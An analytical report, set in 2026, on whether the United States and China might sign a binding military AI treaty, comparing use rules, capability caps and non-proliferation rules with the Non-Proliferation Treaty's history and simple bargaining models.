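# Would Great Powers Sign a Binding Treaty on Military AI That Preserves Their Lead?

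## What a treaty on military AI could restrict, and what it means to lead

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to fight or prepare to fight, including in targeting, autonomous weapons, command support, intelligence and cyber operations. The leading states, those at or near the front, are the United States and China. As of December 2026, no treaty in force deals specifically with military AI, although diplomats, campaigners and researchers have proposed several. Each proposed treaty would need the leading states' signatures to matter, but those states seem to have the least reason to bind themselves.

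The leader's rival, its nearest competitor, would also object to a treaty that leaves the leader in front, because the rival would have to accept second place in law as well as in fact. Even so, states have agreed to a treaty that preserves a lead. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five states kept their nuclear weapons, while nearly all the excluded states, those that the treaty bars from a technology others keep, joined and renounced such weapons.

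Whether leaders could repeat this with AI depends on what the treaty would limit and where they lead. The United States is some months ahead of China in AI models and probably years ahead in chips, but it may not be ahead in some kinds of deployed drones.

### Military AI in 2026

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and marks possible targets for officers to review. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that dates from the 1990s, is a fully autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source. Many small attack drones in Ukraine are only partly autonomous. A pilot chooses the target, and onboard image recognition steers the drone on its final approach if jamming cuts the radio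 link.

People now also use language models to break into computers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The first problem for a treaty is that nobody built those models as weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector looking for military AI would have to look deep into civilian AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably out of reach but that limits on particular uses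 might work. A treaty would therefore have to cover only some part of military AI.

### How a treaty binds

A binding treaty creates duties under international law for the states that join it. A state that has signed the treaty but not ratified it only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The main duties begin once the state has ratified and the treaty has entered into force, usually after an agreed number of ratifications. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. President Clinton signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999, and the United States has never ratified it.

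Most arms treaties allow a party to withdraw on a few months' notice. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and had left by June 2002. No world police force makes the remaining parties comply. CNAS argues that fear of enemy reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.

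A binding treaty therefore constrains states less than the word "binding" suggests. Once ratified, though, it affects military manuals and purchasing rules, and it outlasts the leaders who signed it unless a successor openly withdraws. It can also provide for verification, which means ways for parties to check that others are complying.

A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal duty. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made one when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent told CNBC afterwards, as AsiaOne reported, that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such a promise needs no Senate vote or inspectors, and a government can drop it with few consequences.

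### Three kinds of limit

CNAS sorts arms control by the stage at which it applies: access to the underlying technology, production of the weapon, the number a state may hold, or use in war. Because this report is about keeping a lead, it matters more whether a treaty makes the leading states give anything up. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) comes closer to that distinction. It separates "technology caps", which would restrain every developer, from a regime called NPT+, which would keep a technology from spreading and add norms for its use. Splitting NPT+ in two gives three kinds of limit: caps on every developer, limits on spread, and norms for use.

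A use rule limits what a system may do but leaves states free to build it. It restrains every party that has the system and normally preserves the lead, because states keep their laboratories, chips and most of their weapons. Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding on these grounds, saying that keeping a human involved in major operations had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. But a use rule that forbids something the leader does better than anyone else disadvantages the leader more than the rival.

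A capability cap limits how powerful or numerous systems may be, and it binds the leading states too. What it does to the lead depends on how the negotiators write it. Suppose the leader can put seven units of computing power into training a model and the rival can put in one. (That is roughly the ratio between American and Chinese AI computing power, though no one spends a whole country's chips on a single model.)

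- A ceiling of three units cuts the leader at once and lets the rival keep growing. The ratio falls from 7:1 to 3:1, and then to 1:1 when the rival reaches the ceiling.
- A freeze at present levels holds the ratio at 7:1 for as long as the treaty lasts.
- A ceiling of ten units changes nothing at first. The leader gets there sooner and then has to wait while the rival catches up.

The leader has an obvious reason to dislike the first version, and the rival has one to dislike the second. The third may be attractive because it postpones the argument.

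Caps on AI are also difficult because they may have to leave the parties another way to do what the capped systems do. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, meaning another weapon that does the same military job.

A non-proliferation rule lets states that already have a technology keep it and bars others from acquiring it, so the whole burden falls on the excluded states. The holders' lead over those states stays the same, or grows if the holders keep improving the technology. If the United States and China were both holders, the rule would not affect the gap between them, which would still depend on their own efforts. "A treaty that preserves their lead" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean the lead of both countries over everyone else, which both might want to protect, or the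 American lead over China, which China has no wish to protect.

Four proposals that come up often sort as follows.

| Proposal | Kind of limit | Whom it restrains | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may not launch nuclear weapons | Use rule | The nine nuclear-armed states | Leaves it alone |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Use rule, or a cap of zero if states may not own them either | Every party that has or wants such weapons | Leaves models and chips alone; may shrink a lead in fielded forces |
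| Ceiling on computing power for training a model | Capability cap | Whoever trains the largest models, for now US companies | Shrinks the lead in models if set low enough |
| No exports of advanced chips | Non-proliferation rule | Sellers in form, buyers in effect | Preserves or widens it |

The ban on weapons that target people is the hardest to classify, because its effect on the leader depends on what states promise. If they promise only not to use such weapons, each may keep the hardware and software, and can still lawfully use the same drones to attack tanks. If they also promise not to make or hold them, the leader has to scrap some of what it has. Governments have debated these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN forum that decides by consensus, so any one military power can block a text.

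The training ceiling is less drastic than it looks because it limits the size of a single training run, not the number of chips a state owns. A country with seven times as many chips as another could still run seven times as many copies of a model of the permitted size, and the number of copies matters a lot for sifting intelligence or searching software for weaknesses.

In 2026 the chip ban is American export policy, which does not require China's agreement. A treaty version would need the consent of the other states in the supply chain, and China would be very unlikely to join a treaty that barred it from buying the chips.

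### The lead in models

A lead is one state's advantage over its nearest rival in a specific area. The best-measured lead is in AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data, which run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

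The evidence from 2026 is less clear. In April the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on the Arena ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

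For military purposes that looks premature. Within a week, CAISI and its British counterpart had tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks, including writing working attacks on known software flaws, and found it well below the best recent models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for the top US models. The test was preliminary, and one of the two governments behind it has a stake in the result. But *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a similar lag in cybersecurity for October, when the best open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, scored about the same as the top closed models of six or seven months before.

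Moonshot has since narrowed the general gap. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level earlier associated with a proprietary US model, but it still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

Some estimates seem to contradict this, partly because they measure the gap in percentages rather than months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a small percentage gap can correspond to a lag of several months. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, scored 154, about 6 per cent more than the 145 scored by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September. OpenAI's o3 had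 already reached 147 in April, five months before Qwen3-Max.

The lead in general ability at the end of 2026 seems to be between three and eight months, with hacking towards the upper end. These comparisons cover released models, so they do not show what either country's armed forces or laboratories hold in private. Russia is not a contender, because its best-known models, from the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, are not close to the American or Chinese ones.

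### The lead in chips

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries, including Russia, share the remaining 18 per cent or so. The American share is also rising, and reached 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but a much smaller share of the computing power because its chips are weaker, partly as a result of US export controls.

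These figures count chips by location, but Chinese firms can also rent computing power in data centres abroad, which Washington moved to restrict in November 2026. So 10 per cent probably understates what Chinese developers can use. Spending still suggests a US lead. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

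Any estimate of how long China would need to catch up is a guess. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", but he said so while defending the controls and gave no figure.

Companies hold most of this lead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American firms hold over 70 per cent of global AI computing power, with Google alone holding roughly a quarter. A government must buy, rent or commandeer this computing power for military use, and if it signs a treaty capping that power, it must impose the cap on these firms.

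### The lead in fielded forces

No standard index covers what armies have in service, and the ranking from the first two contests does not carry over to this one. The United States uses Maven widely for targeting and command. It has been slower to field cheap drones in large numbers. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands by August 2025 but reportedly had hundreds. Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones, which gives China an industrial base that the United States lacks. However, China's forces have not fought a major war since 1979.

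Russia is far behind in AI models and chips but has years of experience in drone warfare. President Putin said its forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Most of those needed no AI, and the ones that use it need little computing power. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported finding a small, commercially available Nvidia computer in the V2U, a Russian drone that searches for targets on its own. Russia could therefore lose a good deal from a ban on autonomous weapons but, for now, almost nothing from a ceiling on AI training.

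It is also uncertain how much a large lead in AI would be worth against another nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even a state with massive AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, with no realistic rehearsal, against an enemy free to use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, the leading state gives up less by accepting limits than it may think, and a rival that stays behind is in less danger. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that governments act on what they believe, so a state convinced that its rival was about to gain the ability to launch such a strike might attack first, even if that ability was a fantasy.

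## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. About 185 states without nuclear weapons now belong to it.

### What the treaty requires, and of whom

The treaty's inequality comes from Article IX(3), which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, the UN disarmament office, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested a device in October 1964. The treaty permanently classes every other state as non-nuclear, even if it later builds nuclear weapons. India, which exploded a device in 1974, would therefore have to disarm to join today.

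Articles I and II give the two groups different duties. The five nuclear states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear state make or acquire them. The other members promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. The treaty does not ban the five from helping each other make weapons. The United States, for example, helps Britain design warheads, although it may not transfer one to Britain.

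Article III requires inspections only in the non-nuclear states. Each must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, check all the nuclear material in its civilian programme to ensure that none goes into weapons. The five nuclear states have voluntarily opened some civilian plants to the agency, but nobody inspects their warheads under the treaty. The article also forbids all parties to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under IAEA inspection.

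The non-nuclear states got two promises in return. Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how. Under Article VI, each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline, numerical targets or penalty. The drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and Mexico and other non-nuclear states had to press for an article on it.

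An amendment to the treaty needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, so each can veto any change to its own status. Leaving is fairly easy. Under Article X, a party can withdraw on three months' notice if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Article X also set an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty. That gave the non-nuclear states some leverage over the five, which they gave up in May 1995 when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

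### Why Washington and Moscow worked together

In the 1950s neither superpower acted as if it wanted such a treaty. The Soviet Union helped China work towards a bomb until 1959. The United States stationed nuclear weapons with its European allies, and in 1960 a congressional committee found that US control over some of them was dangerously weak. In Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), *Forum, No. 8*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller finds the delay puzzling because states that want to lock in an advantage should do so when it is greatest, but the superpowers waited until theirs had been shrinking for more than a decade and China's nuclear test had shocked them. He thinks the great powers were "learning on the job" rather than following a plan.

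The Soviet government's main worry was West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, including West Germany, and the Soviet government saw this as a step towards a German bomb. After the United States dropped the plan, the two sides were able to agree on the wording of Article I in late 1966. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN as saying that "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

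The United States worried more about how many countries would get nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and China's test the next year made that prospect look more likely. Both superpowers were also having trouble with allies that had acquired the bomb. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China was already quarrelling with the Soviet Union when it became a nuclear power.

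In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) build their explanation on this trouble with allies and combine two older accounts. In one, the treaty was a grand bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In the other, it was a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to argue that neither account is sufficient alone. A few states want nuclear weapons whatever the rest do, so someone has to coerce them. But coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers have enough only if most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many.

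The superpowers also have to act together when they coerce other states. If Washington alone had cut off a friendly state for starting a weapons programme, Moscow could have offered that state fuel, arms or protection and gained a client. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden. They document this collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and find support for their theory's predictions in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Their theory implies that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to what earlier studies found.

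Nuti thinks the decisive change was the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, and he doubts explanations that rest on disobedient allies. While America was more or less invulnerable, sharing nuclear weapons with allies strengthened NATO at little risk. Once a war in Europe could destroy American cities, Washington wanted as few people as possible in control of nuclear weapons. After the crises over Berlin and Cuba, both governments also wanted to stabilise Europe and the divided Germany at its centre. The NPT was partly a by-product of that change.

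Nuti adds that both superpowers relaxed their opposition to proliferation whenever they had more urgent concerns. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and an armed India looked like a useful counterweight to China. Washington tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building weapons, failed, and settled for asking them not to test or reveal what they had.

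Nuti seems to explain the timing better, at least on the Soviet side, where the diplomat's remark is about Germany rather than unruly allies in general. But a balance between two states does not explain why so many others complied, or why the superpowers kept pressing those that did not. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains both better, and Nuti accepts that the two governments colluded once they had agreed on Article I.

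### Why most excluded states signed

Many of the excluded states feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted their own. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons quickly and easily but had no wish to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. A treaty that prevented West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons therefore had value for Sweden, even though it placed the same restriction on Sweden.

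Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, turns cases like this into a model. It divides the non-nuclear world into pairs of local rivals, each caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if neither armed, but each does best if it alone has the bomb and worst if only its rival does. Let z be the gain from being the only one of the pair with the bomb, which is also the loss from being the only one without it, and let c be the cost of building it. The nuclear powers offer a reward a for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty d for staying out. A state prefers joining and complying to staying out if

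a + c + d ≥ z

and this holds whether or not its rival joins. Suppose that z is 10 and c is 4. The reward and the penalty must then be worth 6 between them. If the rivalry is milder and z is only 5, they need to be worth just 1.

A state might also join and cheat. If inspectors miss a cheat with probability q, and a cheat who gets caught loses the reward and suffers a penalty s, then a member will comply only if

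a + s ≥ (z − c) / (1 − q).

In the example, the required total stays at 6 if inspection is perfect, but rises to 12 if inspectors miss half of all cheats and to 60 if they miss nine in ten.

The nuclear powers still have to choose between offering a single treaty and making separate deals. A single treaty takes little effort to negotiate, but it gives every member the same reward, including many that would have joined for less. Separate deals can match the reward to the state, but each one takes time and effort. Verdier shows that the best mix for the nuclear powers can be a treaty for states that find it easy to comply, the treaty plus private deals for those that find it harder, and exclusion, with some punishment, for those that would demand too much in return for joining.

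The history fits this fairly well. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly and probably would have given up the nuclear option for much less than the treaty offered. South Korea needed extra persuasion. In the 1970s it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for bombs, and the United States blocked the deal by threatening to stop supplies for a reactor and promising to keep American troops in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed.

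Verdier then tests the model on when, if ever, 157 countries ratified the treaty. In any given year, a state with a long-running military rivalry was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar state without one. A superpower's promise to defend a state made ratification 71 per cent more likely, while American aid made little difference. Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, were slower to ratify than others, which Verdier cannot readily explain. Ratification also ran at about half its usual rate from 1977 to 1991, when the countries that exported nuclear technology had stopped coordinating their controls.

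The 71 per cent figure needs some care because it includes the Soviet Union's allies in eastern Europe, which would probably have signed whatever Moscow told them to. The model also treats the nuclear powers as a single player, so it assumes the collusion that Coe and Vaynman try to explain. But the basic finding is plausible: states with dangerous neighbours were reluctant to join, and protection from a superpower persuaded many of them to sign.

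The civilian nuclear technology offered in Article IV seems to have mattered much less. In Gavin and colleagues' forum, Vaynman, drawing on work by Dane Swango, points out that the United States was already providing such help before 1968, and that states did not have to join the treaty to get it. The offer also appealed most to countries with little nuclear technology, which were not the ones that worried Washington.

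### Why India refused, and why France and China waited

India lost a border war to China in 1962 and saw China test a bomb two years later. The treaty's cut-off date made China a lawful nuclear power, and signing would have permanently barred India from building its own bomb. In Verdier's terms, India's z was very high, and nobody offered enough to offset it. Indian diplomats asked the nuclear powers for security guarantees in the mid-1960s but got none they trusted. India also objected on principle that the treaty was discriminatory. *The 11th NPT Review Conference (2026) Was Doomed to Fail*, from the New Delhi defence institute MP-IDSA, still draws attention to the treaty's "structural inequalities".

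The penalty for staying out of the treaty proved bearable. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology tightened their rules, but President Carter exempted India from sanctions. Because the George W. Bush administration had more pressing strategic aims, it later made a nuclear deal with India.

France and China stayed out of the treaty until 1992, although joining would have given them the same privileges as the other three nuclear states. President de Gaulle's government saw the treaty as an attempt by the two superpowers to manage everyone else, but France promised to act as if it had joined. China denounced it as a joint American and Soviet scheme to keep a nuclear monopoly. In 1975 a Chinese vice-premier, Ji Dengkui, told a Romanian counterpart that treaties were pieces of paper that could be torn up, and cited Henry Kissinger as his authority.

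France and China lost very little by staying out of the treaty, because Article IX(3) would count them as nuclear-weapon states whenever they chose to join. Until then, they were also not bound by Article I, which bars nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries get the bomb. China reportedly used that freedom in the early 1980s to give Pakistan a bomb design.

By 1992 the Cold War was over, so joining the treaty no longer looked like submission to two superpowers. France and China could also join without giving up any warheads. The 1991 Gulf War had exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member, which employed 7,000 people and had escaped Western inspectors for nearly a decade. Verdier argues that this discovery helped bring France back into closer cooperation on export controls. China was trying to recover from its isolation after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989,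 and joining the treaty was an easy way to look responsible.

### A lead over newcomers, but not over each other

Like any non-proliferation rule, the NPT did not regulate the gaps between the states that already had the weapons. No article limits how many nuclear weapons those states may have, how good the weapons may be or how fast they may be built. In 1968 the United States had roughly 29,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 9,000. By the end of the 1970s the Soviet stockpile was larger. China had a few dozen warheads in 1968 and about 600 by 2025.

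The NPT did not limit the five states' arsenals, which made it much easier for Moscow to sign. The Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States, and the treaty left it free to catch up while keeping the bomb away from West Germany. The NPT is therefore no evidence that Moscow would have accepted a treaty that held it to a third of the American stockpile. The two superpowers negotiated limits on their own arsenals separately and reached the first of them in 1972.

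The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a leader and its rival may sign a treaty that keeps both ahead of everyone else, but it does not show that a rival will accept one that keeps it behind the leader.

### Whether the five kept their promise to disarm

The excluded states' main complaint is that the five never honoured Article VI. Verdier agrees about at least two of them, writing in a footnote that the United States and the Soviet Union "never delivered on this promise".

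The usual defence, made most often by American officials, is that the article requires states to negotiate in good faith but not to succeed. The article also applies to "each of the Parties", so the five are not the only ones responsible. Defenders can also point to the fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, mostly because Washington and Moscow dismantled many of theirs.

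Critics reply that the International Court of Justice read the duty more strictly. In a non-binding 1996 opinion, its judges agreed unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. The cuts also probably owed more to the end of the Cold War than to Article VI, and none of the five states has come close to giving up its nuclear weapons.

The defence was credible while the two largest holders were negotiating reductions, but it is much weaker in 2026. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February with nothing to replace it. *A Broken Bargain*, from the British think tank BASIC, reports that Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but Washington had not reciprocated by the time the NPT's members met in New York that spring for their review conference. It adds that all the nuclear-armed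 states are modernising their forces and that several, including China, are expanding them.

At the conference, the five forced the removal of language that called on them to begin disarmament negotiations, and then of milder requests for transparency, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). It is hard to see how a state can pursue negotiations in good faith while deleting a request to start them. The UN's disarmament chief warned the conference that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other states would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

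So far, though, the non-nuclear states have mostly kept to the treaty. North Korea is the only state to announce its withdrawal, and it did so to build its own weapons, not to protest about Article VI. Many of the richer non-nuclear states, such as Japan and Germany, also rely on American nuclear protection. Francis Gavin, who introduces the forum on the treaty's origins, notes that this protection required the United States to have more nuclear forces. Fast disarmament might therefore have pushed some of these allies towards building their own bombs. Article VI probably made the treaty easier to defend at home and at the UN, but concerns about neighbours and American security guarantees seem to have done more to keep states in it.

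### The treaty after the 2026 Review Conference

The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate obstacle was a paragraph on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never submitted the draft for adoption.

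Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to this one regional issue and argues that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Chatham House thinks the conference might have broken down anyway over something else. Russia wanted to delete text on North Korea's weapons programme, and delegates had not settled a dispute over the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russia occupies. Chatham House's view looks more convincing because the disputes continued after the conference. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions in late November over disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear energy.

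The treaty remains in force even when a conference ends without an agreed document. Its record on the spread of weapons is also good. More than 30 states have explored building a bomb, but only nine have one now. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear powers. This probably gives them too much credit, because many of the first states to join had little interest in the bomb anyway.

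Enforcement is the more serious problem. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty works only while the leading nuclear powers put pressure on the same states. In 2026 they disagreed about which states to pressure. The United States had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and wanted the review conference in New York to single Iran out. Russia and China joined Iran in blocking even a procedural agreement on how to improve future reviews, and Russia tried to shield North Korea from criticism. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, had argued in January that the superpowers still had good reason to cooperate on nuclear policy, but they showed little sign of doing so at the conference.

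## When a leading state gains by signing, and when its rival will agree

The NPT left the United States and the Soviet Union free to compete with each other. A treaty that also fixed the gap between a leader and its rival would be harder to negotiate, because the two sides want opposite things from it. But both would like to avoid the expense and danger of competition. Each side therefore weighs the benefits of cooperating against its wish for the best possible terms, an idea that Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, traces to the economist Thomas Schelling.

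### What the leader gains and loses

A leader that signs a limit on military AI could gain in four ways:

- It spends less on weapons that it would have bought only to stay ahead.
- It faces fewer accidents and unwanted escalations. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give the example of an AI system that misreads intelligence, concludes that an enemy is about to attack and recommends striking first.
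- It keeps a lead that it might otherwise lose. This matters most to a leader that expects its rival to catch up.
- It has fewer newcomers to worry about, if the treaty also slows the spread of the technology. Criminals have already stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed.

It could also lose in four ways:

- It gives up any future growth in its lead.
- Inspectors may learn its secrets.
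- The rival may cheat and gain a dangerous advantage before anyone notices.
- Civilians may lose some of the benefits of AI, because a cap on chips or large models applies whatever people use them for.

The rival's gains and losses are similar, except that it loses the chance to catch up and no longer has to fear the leader pulling further ahead.

Weisiger thinks avoiding a major crisis or war is worth more than saving money on weapons. But governments have to believe the danger is real. It took the Cuban missile crisis to convince Cold War leaders. Weisiger, writing about nuclear arms control in January 2024, saw nothing comparable in present rivalries.

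### An illustrative model

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates when both sides would sign. Let d be the military edge that a treaty leaves the leader, worth +d to the leader and −d to the rival. If the race continues without a treaty, the leader expects to end up with an edge of D_L, while the rival expects the leader's edge to be D_R. Signing saves the leader S_L and the rival S_R in money and danger, after subtracting the cost of inspections and the risk that the other side cheats.

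The leader gets d + S_L if it signs and D_L if it races, so it signs if

d ≥ D_L − S_L.

The rival gets −d + S_R if it signs and −D_R if it races, so it signs if

d ≤ D_R + S_R.

Some value of d satisfies both conditions only if

D_L − D_R ≤ S_L + S_R.

In other words, the combined savings have to be at least as large as the disagreement about how the race would go.

Suppose the leader expects an edge of 12 and the rival expects to narrow it to 2. Their expectations differ by 10, so the treaty must save them at least 10 in total for both to agree.

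| Savings for each side | Smallest edge the leader accepts | Largest edge the rival accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6 | No deal |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | An edge of exactly 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | Any edge from 6 to 8 |

Now suppose the edge today is 10 and the treaty would freeze it there. With savings of 6 each, the leader gets 16 from signing and 12 from racing, so it wants to sign. The rival gets −4 from signing and −2 from racing, so it refuses unless the leader pays it at least 2. The leader can pay up to 4 without ending up worse off than if it raced. If the savings are only 4 each, no payment will work, because the rival needs at least 4 and the leader gains only 2 by signing.

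A rival will sign a treaty that keeps it behind if it expects to be about as far behind without one. The size of the lead does not matter by itself. If both sides expected the leader's edge to be 50, they could agree to keep it at 50 even if the treaty saved them little.

The United States and China probably do not agree that closely about the future. American officials can point to their country's growing share of computing power, and Chinese officials to the fact that their country's models trail by only a few months even though its companies have far fewer chips. Both governments have some reason for optimism, which makes D_L − D_R larger.

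A use rule avoids most of this problem because it does not lock in either side's advantage. The race continues whether or not the two sides sign, so each needs only a small saving from the rule to make signing worthwhile. The savings are probably smaller than those from a cap, but they do not have to make up for a disagreement about who would win the race.

The model resembles James Fearon's 1995 theory of war, which tries to explain why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Fearon's main reasons were that states hide what they know, cannot trust each other's promises and, less often, fight over prizes they cannot divide. Any of these problems could also prevent a treaty on military AI.

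### Hidden strength and bluffing

Governments disagree about the future partly because each knows things about its own programme that others don't. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems are. This would help each judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous.

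The leader and its rival both have reasons to exaggerate. The rival wants the leader to think that its lead will soon disappear, so that the leader will settle for a smaller one. The leader wants the rival to think that catching up is hopeless. Each knows the other's motives, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says.

Both states also have reason to hide how much they want a treaty. With savings of 6 each, the leader in the example would accept an edge of 6, but it would do better by convincing the rival that it needs 8. Weisiger thinks arms control advocates in Washington, Beijing and Moscow all worry that looking eager would invite the other side to demand political concessions. American officials, for example, would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a nuclear agreement.

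*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) describes a Soviet bluff that backfired. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000.

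The United States was ahead but thought it was behind, and a state that thinks it is behind has little reason to accept a freeze. Khrushchev's boast therefore helped produce an American build-up that left the Soviet Union much further behind.

Openness might have prevented that build-up, but it can also make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states that are racing to build a risky military technology. Each starts with a certain research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety means slower progress. If a state wins, its technology works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for both. The chance of winning depends on a state's lead in performance and on m, which measures how decisive a small lead is:

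chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

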